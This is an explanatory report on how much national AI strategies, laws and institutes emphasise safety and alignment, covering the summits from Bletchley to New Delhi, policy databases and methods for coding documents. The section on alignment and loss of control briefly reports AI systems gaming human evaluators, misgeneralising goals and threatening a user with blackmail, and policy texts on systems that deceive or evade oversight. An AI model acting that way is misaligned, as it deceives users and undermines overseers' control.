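# How much national AI policies emphasise safety and alignment, and how this differs between countries

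## What governments mean by AI safety, and how it entered their policies

In public policy, AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Governments began to publish national AI plans in 2017, and the early plans were mostly about research, skills and growth. Safety became a subject for heads of government in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first of four international summits. The word has since spread through strategies, laws and the names of public institutes, but officials do not all mean the same thing by it. Some are concerned about a future system that nobody can switch off, and others about diagnostic software that gives a hospital wrong answers or a recruitment tool that discriminates against women. Any count of "safety initiatives" therefore depends heavily on which of these concerns it includes.

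### Initiatives, strategies, laws and institutes

A government AI initiative is any public act or programme about AI, such as a strategy, law, guideline, institute, fund or project. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of more than 1,000 of them. They vary widely. The 2025 policy timeline in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, includes a broad American strategy (the AI Action Plan), an Italian AI law, Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and an American programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

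*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counted a document as a national AI strategy only if it was wholly about AI and covered the whole country. It included documents called "action plans" or "policy frameworks" if they met these criteria, but excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector, such as the Canadian defence department's AI strategy. It searched 205 countries and found 95 with a published strategy by the end of 2025.

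The exclusions matter because a government can put its most serious thinking about dangerous AI into a defence or security document, which studies of national strategies will miss. Only 15 of the 74 national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read closely had national security among their goals, and they suggest that governments may be dealing with it in separate security strategies.

A national AI strategy states what a government intends to do. Stanford HAI warns that its map of these strategies records only plans and has no information on whether governments carried them out. A law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, has staff and equipment. A funding programme provides money, and the British government alone committed about $1.6 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024.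 A simple count of initiatives can give a strategy with one paragraph on safety the same weight as an institute that works only on safety.

### Three senses of safety

In the narrow sense, safety means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from misaligned systems, loss of control and dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, uses this sense when it warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

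The middle sense covers the robustness, security and safe operation of any AI system, however modest. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is typical in stating that advancing "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most economic and social benefit from the technology.

In the wide sense, AI safety covers any concern with AI risk, ethics, rights or trust. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit wrote that "Principles for AI safety and security include transparency, interpretability and explainability; privacy and accountability", and also listed human oversight and data protection. The Australian Government republished their statement with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

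The narrower meanings of "AI safety" mostly fall within the broader ones. A passage about AI systems escaping control is also about AI risk, but a passage about privacy is seldom about escaping control. A count that uses the broad meaning will therefore always be the largest, and it may be too large to show differences between countries. For example, 68 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read endorse the ethical use of AI.

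Searching for the word "safety" is also unreliable. It would miss the robustness sentence above, because the word appears nowhere in the New Delhi declaration, and it would catch the Seoul sentence, most of which concerns openness and rights. One document also often uses several senses of safety. Three paragraphs after that list of principles, the Seoul ministers turned to safety in its narrowest sense, discussing systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The Bletchley governments listed fairness, bias and privacy before catastrophic harm. It is usually more accurate to assign a sense to a passage than to a whole document.

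### Alignment, loss of control and security

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which describes alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The report leaves open whose intentions count. Depending on the context, they may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society, and these can conflict.

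The problem arises because developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave after training. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers give the system a goal that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, researchers used people's feedback on a system's answers to improve it, and the system became better at convincing the evaluators that it was right without becoming more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

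Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no easy way to regain it. It differs from misalignment, which is a property of a system. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control: the systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they have a tendency to use those capabilities that way, and people have deployed them where they have the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or critical infrastructure. Misalignment would create that tendency, but so would a person who deliberately instructed a system to evade control. A misaligned system can also remain under control. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended, but its developer remained in charge of it throughout.

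Experts disagree a good deal about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In a slower, "passive" version, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really make them. In policy documents, "human oversight" can mean a safeguard against either version, or just an official who checks an automated benefits decision.

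Safety and security are easier to distinguish in technical definitions than in government policies. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and a secure system as one that resists technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) is therefore a breach of security, while a model that helps a customer make a toxin is unsafe even if nobody tampered with it. But governments also use "security" to mean national security, the protection of the state against its enemies, and the British and American governments have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. A document about "AI security" may therefore cover the protection of servers, threats from hostile states, or much the same risks that an earlier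 document called safety risks.

### From research plans to summits

Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. The governments that moved early were few and technologically advanced. According to Faveri and Bhasin, their strategies of 2017 to 2019 centred on research investment, training and attracting talent, and broad ethical commitments. Safety in the wide sense was therefore an early theme, but one among several in documents about competitiveness. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a strategy, and by the end of 2022, 68 did. Many of the larger economies have since revised their first strategies, and Faveri and Bhasin note that the newer versions give more weight to safety frameworks, computing power and control over national data.

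The OECD AI Principles of May 2019 gave governments a common vocabulary. The OECD's members and a handful of other countries adopted them as a non-binding standard built on five values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Safety is named in one of the five, in the middle sense that an AI system should work reliably and withstand attack. The other four fall under the wide sense of safety. A government could endorse all five without taking a view on whether advanced AI might escape human control.

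That question reached heads of government at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government convened it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and said that the companies building the models have a particularly strong responsibility for testing them. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and the summit led to the International AI Safety Report.

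Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit dropped "safety" from its name. Leaders there agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK Government, in which safety is one of three linked goals. They also backed the creation of AI safety institutes and a network to connect them. Despite the change of name, the ministers' statement from the second day is more specific about narrow-sense risks than the Bletchley text. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, and that the "misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems needed to be prevented. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which the risks would be severe.

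The main shift away from safety came at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) prioritises access to AI for poorer countries, openness, avoiding market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. It includes "safe" as one adjective in a list. One short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" commends the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, then turns to information integrity and transparency. That paragraph does not mention loss of control or weapons.

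The United States and the United Kingdom both attended in Paris but refused to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. The BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC he found it hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The Americans gave no reason, but the Law Gazette pointed to Vice President JD Vance's speech, which set out the American wish to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The refusals are therefore very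 weak evidence of how much either government cared about safety.

India called the fourth meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. It was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, including affordable access to AI, economic growth, skills and energy efficiency. The theme closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which the governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures and a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026), a news agency report, contrasts this focus on development with the significant emphasis on frontier risks at the three earlier summits. That contrast fits Bletchley and Seoul, but it fits Paris less well because the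 move towards development had already happened there.

The table lists who signed, and which members of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, did not.

| Summit | Signatories | G20 countries not on the list | List published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa | UK Government |
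| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU; only ten of these countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration | Argentina, Brazil, China, Russia, South Africa | Australian Government |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Argentina, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | Prime Minister of Canada |
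| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye | Embassy of India, Belgrade |

The number of endorsers varies by source and date. Press reports gave 60 or 61 countries for Paris. The New Delhi total was still rising after the summit closed, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put it at 91 endorsers on 24 February. A country missing from a list may not have refused to endorse the text, since the Bletchley and Seoul texts name only the governments represented at those summits.

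More governments signed the meetings' closing texts after these dropped the narrow sense of safety, and the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the one from New Delhi. The change may have made agreement easier, but the meetings also grew, to more than 100 countries in Paris and about 118 in New Delhi, so more signatures were likely in any case. Signing a non-binding text also commits a government to little. The American government refused one such text in 2025 and endorsed another, with less about safety in it, a year later.

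Evidence of what a government does about safety at home has to come from its own strategies, laws, institutes and programmes. What share of these initiatives addresses safety, and in which of the three senses? Which countries have the most safety initiatives? Do governments describe the problem, its causes and its remedies differently when they write about safety than when they write about AI in general?

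## Choosing the record of initiatives to count from

The share of a government's AI initiatives that concern safety can depend heavily on which kinds of initiative are counted. A government might have one AI strategy that leaves safety out, one AI law with a chapter on safety, one AI safety institute and 17 chatbots for taxpayers and patients. The share would be 10% (2 of 20 entries) in a register of all its AI initiatives, 100% in a register of laws and zero in a register of strategies, and all three figures would be correct.

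Nobody has a complete register of what governments do about AI. People compiled the existing lists mainly for other purposes, such as showing officials what other countries have tried or helping researchers follow new rules. Anyone who wants to calculate the share of initiatives that address safety has to use one of these lists and work out how its contents skew the result.

### The OECD.AI Policy Navigator

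The OECD's database is the natural starting point because it covers almost every kind of initiative, from statutes to chatbots. It is now called the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, but also goes by Global AI Initiatives Navigator, or GAIIN. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a search tool that draws on the database, lists its size as 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions. The OECD launched that tool in June 2026 with *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit* (2026). The database was much smaller in July 2025, when *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* announced a redesign and mentioned a little over 1,300 initiatives.

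Entries come from OECD analysts and from national contact points, officials whom governments appoint to report on their AI policies. Reporting is voluntary. New submissions appear on the site immediately and are reviewed afterwards, and the contact points' data are validated twice a year. The OECD does not check whether an initiative works.

The OECD database has had loose entry criteria. *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, last updated in February 2023, allowed officials to include a data protection law or a quantum computing programme as long as it mentioned AI or a related field.

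An entry can have fields for the responsible organisation, category, type of initiative, status, start and end year, whether the initiative is binding, target sectors and the OECD AI Principles it addresses. The entry for the *Joint AI Center* has all of these, but many entries have fewer, which makes filtering for safety unreliable. Even if every entry had the principles field, it would capture safety only in the middle sense. The field appears in the entry for South Korea's AI safety institute, *인공지능안전연구소*, but not in the entries for the British and Canadian institutes, so a search by principle would miss both.

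The Navigator also has subject tags, including "AI Safety". Analysts gave that tag to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the British entry, and to *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), but not to *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), which has the words in its title and the same category and type as the British institute. A text search for "safety" would find all three, but it would also find Madrid's rules for its city council's use of AI, because their description mentions safety alongside ethics and transparency. The filters are good enough for drawing up a list of candidates, but somebody then has to read the entries.

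Safety bodies also seem to have been added to the Navigator late. The British institute dates from November 2023, but an OECD analyst added its entry on 17 July 2026. The Canadian institute was added on 20 July, some 20 months after the government announced it, and the Japanese one on 30 July. South Korea's AI law, the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), passed in December 2024 and was added on 1 July 2026. By contrast, the American contact point added *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published it. Four late entries do not prove a general pattern, and earlier versions of some of them may have existed under other names. If the British entry had no earlier version, any measure of the safety share taken from the Navigator in June 2026 omitted the British institute, the world's first government AI safety institute.

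For the same reason, the date an entry was added is a poor guide to when governments became interested in safety. A chart by date of entry would show a burst of activity in July 2026, but only because analysts in Paris spent a few weeks catching up. The start year is better for showing a trend, although later additions will keep changing the figures for past years.

A bigger problem for the denominator is that many entries describe a use of AI rather than a policy about it. On one page of the listing in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, 12 of the 20 initiatives are AI tools for public services, including a Canadian chatbot for tax questions, a Brazilian search engine for audit reports and a program that drafts tender documents. These tools enlarge the denominator, but almost none could ever enter the numerator. Six of the 20 initiatives come from cities, provinces or other local bodies. One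 page is not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole Navigator.

The effect can be large. If 65 of the 1,300 entries in July 2025 (5%) had concerned safety, and none of the thousand or so added over the next year did, the share would have fallen to 2.8% even if no government had dropped a safety programme. There is some reason to expect this kind of drift. Before launching its search tool, the OECD looked for missing initiatives to illustrate the policy options in the accompanying questionnaire. Safety is not one of the questionnaire's six headings, which range from computing power to education, though oversight comes under governance.

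### What an audit found in 2022

The most thorough test of the OECD record, *Building Trust in AI* (2023), is now several years old. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of trade and technology policy, carried it out for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. She and a research assistant checked everything that 62 governments (61 countries and the European Union) had reported by 25 August 2022 against the governments' own websites.

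The record then held 814 initiatives. Thirty were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Australia's doctoral scholarships in AI, for instance, appeared twice under different titles. Some links were dead. Other entries were programmes that had begun long before AI policy existed. Italy listed a supercomputing centre from 1969, Belgium a nanoelectronics centre from 1984, and Australia a scheme from 1991 for joint projects between researchers and industry. Aaronson could not work out what Simplex, a Portuguese programme for simplifying official paperwork, had to do with AI.

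Governments said they had evaluated 48 of the 780 initiatives, but Aaronson found only four evaluations. Of the other 44, three seemed to be in progress, 27 had no link, eight linked to ordinary reports, and the rest linked to error pages, websites without the evaluation or, in one case, a Japanese document that she could not translate. As CIGI describes the four evaluations, only one assessed an AI programme, Canada's national AI strategy. The others dealt with a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and the Norwegian data protection authority, the last of these in 2011. An entry in the record is therefore evidence that a government announced an initiative, but rarely that the initiative achieved anything.

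Blank and duplicate entries barely affect a share. The OECD filed 170 initiatives under its theme of values-based principles for trustworthy AI, which is close to safety in the wide sense. These make up 20.9% of all 814 entries, or 21.8% of the 780 that remain without blanks and duplicates. The choice of what to count matters far more. Aaronson also looked for initiatives with "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title and found 41, about 5%. The same record on the same day therefore gives a wide-sense share of either 5% or 22%. The lower figure is not a strict minimum, because the 41 include a South African study of the ethics of genetics.

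Governments' omissions are harder to correct. OECD staff told Aaronson that contact points do not always know what every agency in their country is doing, and that some report everything while others report much less. The number of entries for a country therefore depends partly on how diligent its contact points are. Many countries took part in UNESCO's work on an agreement about the ethics of AI, but only Argentina and Egypt listed it. Russia had reported nothing, while Colombia and Turkey were among the most active reporters, ahead of many countries with larger AI industries.

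Aaronson sees some value in this selectiveness, since what officials choose to list shows what they consider important. That is a fair point for a study of emphasis. If a government runs a safety institute and its contact point leaves it out, the reason may be that the institute has little standing at home. But the contact point may also just be busy and work in another ministry, and readers can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

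The OECD has fixed some of these problems. By the time the study appeared, the OECD had removed an Australian code of research conduct and a Lithuanian bioethics committee. The 2025 redesign brought better filters and quicker updates, and *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) lets users see who submitted or changed each entry and when. Regular validation should catch more dead links and duplicates. Some gaps remain. The database lists itself as an initiative, and the overview in that entry, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), still read "To be determined" when an analyst last updated it, five months after the entry was created. The OECD also acknowledges that it needs more examples from poorer countries and non-member countries. Low counts for Africa or Central Asia may therefore reflect incomplete reporting.

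### AGORA

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is a collection of legal and regulatory texts run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Purdue University. Its inclusion criteria are much stricter than those of the OECD, which would accept a document that mentions AI only in passing. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, limit it to laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that address AI "directly and substantively". They exclude older general laws, even those that plainly bind AI developers. For example, they would include a regulation applying the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to discriminatory AI, but not the Act itself.

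An annotator reads each AGORA document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply, and a second annotator reviews the result. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application. To test the method, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Agreement between the pairs, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect, averaged 0.83 but ranged from 0.43 to 1 across individual codes. The reliability of a safety share calculated from AGORA therefore depends on which code is used.

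Its main weakness for international comparison is its uneven coverage of countries. At the launch in July 2024, 140 of the 168 fully annotated documents were American federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The rest came from American states and cities, the Chinese central government and the European Commission. The collection focused on texts in English. The balance may have changed since, but a pooled share calculated from the launch version would mostly reflect American policy. If 10% of the 140 federal documents and 50% of the other 28 had addressed safety, the pooled share would have been 17%, which is not accurate for either group.

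AGORA also splits long laws into pieces. The annual American defence authorisation act contains scattered provisions on AI, and AGORA treats each one as a separate document. One act of Congress can therefore add a dozen documents to the denominator, while a single-subject law elsewhere adds one. When AGORA launched, its codes applied to whole documents, so one clause about safety was enough to mark a long regulation as addressing it.

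AGORA leaves out chatbots, scholarships and supercomputers, so its safety share will usually be higher than the OECD's. The difference comes from the subject matter, since governments deal with risks through laws. AGORA is the better source for studying which risks they deal with, and researchers at MIT and CSET have used it this way. It is a poor source for studying institutes, because a body that tests models but has no statutory basis may leave no text for AGORA to collect.

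### Digital Policy Alert and lists of strategies

Digital Policy Alert is a Swiss-run tracker of changes in digital policy, including AI policy, and has concentrated on the larger economies. It describes a policy change as a series of dated events. Its entry *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), for example, covers an American announcement of 17 February 2026 and gives its status as "under deliberation". Entries have fields for the policy area, the instrument, the economic activity affected, the branch of government and the level at which the measure applies.

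The tracker's dates and status make it useful for following legislation, but counting its events gives more weight to slow parliaments. A bill that passes through five stages produces five events, while a decree signed by a minister produces one. Labels can also mislead. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025) lists "testing requirement" as its policy instrument, although the two governments published a report on tests. Anyone adding up testing requirements would therefore count a rule that the entry does not describe. The entry comes under "design and testing standards", the category closest to safety, which also includes work on making AI agents compatible with one another.

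Lists of national AI strategies are much simpler. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that ranks governments on their readiness for AI, keeps one, and Faveri and Bhasin have another, of 95 countries with a strategy. The unit is clear, and large countries cannot dominate the count because each government counts once however many programmes it runs. These lists exclude chatbots, but they also exclude everything else that isn't a strategy, including institutes, laws and defence plans.

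Such lists also record intentions from different dates. A strategy from 2019 stays on the list until the government replaces it, though it could hardly cover frontier models that did not yet exist. A country that revised its plan after the Bletchley summit will look more concerned about safety than one that did not, even if the second has since opened a safety institute. The strategies are written in dozens of languages, so a researcher who reads only English has to rely on translations or drop countries, and those countries are not a random selection.

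x.Machina is a less obvious candidate for a denominator. It sorts AI policies by a typology of its own, which is more useful for comparing how governments frame AI than for counting what they do.

### Matching the record to the question

The rule is to write down what the share is a share of before picking the record. The table applies this rule to four common questions.

| Question | Record | Denominator | Main correction |
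|---|---|---|---|
| How much of all government activity on AI concerns safety? | OECD.AI Policy Navigator | National initiatives, without AI tools for public services | Read the entries instead of trusting tags |
| How much AI law concerns safety, and which risks does it cover? | AGORA | Enacted laws and regulations, one jurisdiction at a time | Put the pieces of split laws back together |
| Is safety taking up more of new regulation? | Digital Policy Alert | Policy changes that began in a given period | Count each change once, whatever its number of events |
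| How many governments make safety part of their national plan? | Oxford Insights or Faveri and Bhasin | Countries with a strategy | Compare strategies of similar age |

The Navigator is the best of these records for measuring how much national AI policies emphasise safety, mainly because it is the only one that covers strategies, laws, institutes and funds together for so many countries. Its faults are considerable but mostly known. The most important step is removing the public-service tools, which requires a written rule because a chatbot with published safeguards could be classified either way. It is also worth reporting the share with the tools included, so that readers can see how much removing them changes the result.

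Adding missing safety bodies by hand to correct for their late arrival biases the count towards safety. A researcher who knows the field will think of a missing safety institute but not a missing fund for AI in agriculture, so safety's share of the record rises. A fairer method is to pick a few countries, search their government websites for missing initiatives of every kind, and check whether safety is more common among these than among the initiatives already in the record.

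Checking the result against a second record helps, but less so if the two records share sources. AGORA's screeners use the OECD's observatory as one of their sources, so if both omit a country's law, the omissions may have the same cause. Agreement between the Navigator and a separate search for strategies is stronger evidence. The researcher should also save a dated copy of the data, because the share will change in a record that gains about a thousand entries in a year.

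## Deciding whether a document addresses safety or alignment

Once a researcher has a list of initiatives, somebody has to read them and decide which ones concern safety. Social scientists call this coding, and its result depends heavily on the instructions. Arnold and colleagues give AGORA's annotators an example from an American rule on software that looks for lesions in the gut: "Clinical performance testing must demonstrate that the device performs as intended". The tests must reflect the conditions in which doctors will use the device and cover all adverse events.

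This sentence is about safety in the middle sense, because it requires an AI system to work reliably, and therefore also in the wide sense. It is not about safety in the narrow sense. A device that overlooks a tumour can lead to a patient's death, but it is not an advanced AI system that might escape control or help someone build a weapon. The sentence is not about alignment either, because the tests concern accuracy and nothing in it deals with a system pursuing the wrong goal. A coder who only matched words to definitions might still mark it as alignment, because "performs as intended" is close to the definition.

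### Writing the rule

A good rule contains a definition, examples of what does and does not count, and an instruction for doubtful cases. AGORA's annotators consider only operative text, the part of a law that requires, funds or forbids something, and they count only what it states or directly implies. A preamble about the risk of losing control of AI therefore does not count if the articles that follow only cover scholarships.

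That works for laws but not for national strategies, which have hardly any operative text. For strategies, it makes more sense to look for a commitment. Under a rule for the narrow sense, a passage might count if the government commits to preventing, testing for or studying severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of control, misaligned behaviour or dangerous capabilities. Mentions of "safe" or "trustworthy" AI would not count unless the passage names such a harm, and human oversight would count only where the worry is that people could lose control of a system.

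The next choice is whether to code whole documents or individual passages. Coding whole documents is quick, but it gives a 200-page strategy many more chances to mention safety than a two-page one. Coding passages avoids this and gives others a quotation to check, but it requires a second rule for combining the passages into a result for each document. If one safety passage is enough, a passing mention can decide the result, whereas averaging over all passages can mean that a serious chapter on safety has little effect on the result for a long document. Programmes and institutes are harder still to code because many have no founding text. It is better to code their mandate or budget line than the short description an official entered in a database.

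Reviewers must also decide whether a brief mention of safety counts or whether a document must contain specific measures. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, scored 684 American federal documents from AGORA, including some bills that never passed, on a three-level scale. A document scored 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it set out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. A language model assigned the scores after a trial. In that trial, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, five models and six human reviewers coded the same six documents.

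| Risk | Documents that at least mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 (10.4%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) |

The bottom row is the closest to alignment. The 48.5% and 1.5% figures come from the same documents and the same model, yet someone could cite the first to argue that the US government takes safety seriously or the second to argue that it doesn't.

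*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a stricter threshold. It reserves its top score for enforceable provisions, and no voluntary framework reaches that score on any risk. This threshold tests legal force reasonably well but emphasis poorly, since it would exclude nearly every national strategy. The best practice for comparing countries is to publish two shares, one for mentions and one for provisions.

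### Keyword search, human coders and language models

Keyword search takes the least work and gives the same result every time. It typically errs by counting a word regardless of what it means in context, as it would with the summit texts from Seoul and New Delhi. A longer list of keywords finds more relevant texts, but also more irrelevant ones.

Topic modelling is a more refined way of counting words. Software groups passages with similar language, and people then interpret the groups. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to eight EU documents and got 227 groups of sentences, about 14% of which made too little sense to interpret. The method can find themes that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot apply a definition that a researcher has written in advance.

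Human coders can apply a definition, but they typically err by classifying borderline cases inconsistently. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, two coders agreed on only 43 of 75 classifications (57%). Of the 32 disagreements, 21 fell at two borders, one of them between a clear prohibition and a potential breach. The coders agreed 88% of the time on the simpler question of whether students had to disclose their use of AI. Deciding whether a passage addresses safety is more like the harder classification task.

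Language models can also apply a written definition to thousands of documents. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with people on tasks from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students and 13 models coded the same 100 texts from each study, using the same instructions. Agreement among the students, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. It was 0.43 for climate security, the concept most like AI safety. All the models except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and they had trouble with the same texts.

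The most practical result came from rewriting the instructions for one task, which was to judge whether speakers discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models improved too. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. The students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably have started with higher agreement.

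*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, found a similar result. GPT-5.2 decided whether each passage acknowledged a risk and had to quote evidence for its decision. Its agreement with individual human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between the humans.

Language models typically err by misreading a category and repeating the mistake throughout the corpus, which good average agreement can hide. A tired human's mistakes are more scattered, so some cancel out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that its model did not interpret the category "governance failure" well enough for anyone to rely on the result. The model's instructions, as Hung and colleagues print them, include a note that a document describing governance structures does not count unless it also explains how they might fail. Their total for governance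 failure, 267 documents, is the second highest of 24 risks, which looks suspicious given the warning. A model could easily make the same mistake with a category such as "alignment", because policy documents also use the word for aligning regulations, standards and budgets.

### One word for safety and security

All three methods are harder to apply to documents that are not in English. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as do the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two. That may be an overstatement, since Korean also has separate words, but several of the languages in which governments write most about AI do use one word for both.

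A keyword search for *Sicherheit* or *seguridad*, the German and Spanish words for safety, will also count references to cybersecurity, national security and social security. It will even count *Rechtssicherheit* and *seguridad jurídica*, which mean legal certainty, something governments promise businesses in almost every AI strategy. Germany and Spain would then appear much more concerned about safety than Ireland, purely because of their vocabulary.

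The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and English translations hide this ambiguity because the translator has to choose one. CSET chose "safety" for a Chinese standard on generative AI, while DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "AI security" for the same word. A researcher who searched the English versions for "safety" would find the standard and miss the white paper.

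Even a careful translation does not show which sense of safety applies. The standard that CSET translated lists more than 30 risks under the one word, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and wrong answers about China's political system. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Most of the risks in the standard fit the wide sense, but the political ones arguably fit none of the three, so the rule has to state in advance how to treat them.

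The best approach is to code each passage by the harm it describes rather than the word it uses for safety or security. *For Policy's Sake*, an online essay on AI regulation, links safety to harm from a system's own behaviour and security to outside threats. Coders can apply this distinction in any language by asking what would cause the damage. Some cases fit both categories, such as an attacker tricking a self-driving car into overlooking pedestrians, and need a code for both. Keeping the original term beside each coded passage lets someone who reads the language check the decision later.

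### A test by the Japan AI Safety Institute

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) at the Japan AI Safety Institute tested how much it matters which language model reads the documents. They compared the British institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the American AI Action Plan of 2025, South Korea's AI law, a guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and a French strategic review.

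The comparison used a list of 15 activities that the Japanese institute had drawn from the Seoul Declaration and a 2023 G7 agreement. Some are clearly about safety, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and incident reporting. Others, such as education and support for small firms, hardly count as safety even in the wide sense.

ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities in each document, with supporting quotations, and assigned each activity to exactly one of the 15 headings. If its confidence was below 0.6, it had to flag the case and name the next best heading. Five other models then used these extracts to compare every pair of documents under each heading. Each model summarised the two texts, described their differences and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

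The scores depended substantially on the model, even though all five models had the same extracts and instructions. Scores differed especially widely on labelling AI-generated content, and they also differed on several headings for the Canadian document, a review of a research programme. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 often gave very different scores, and Nemotron's scores tended to differ from those of all the other models.

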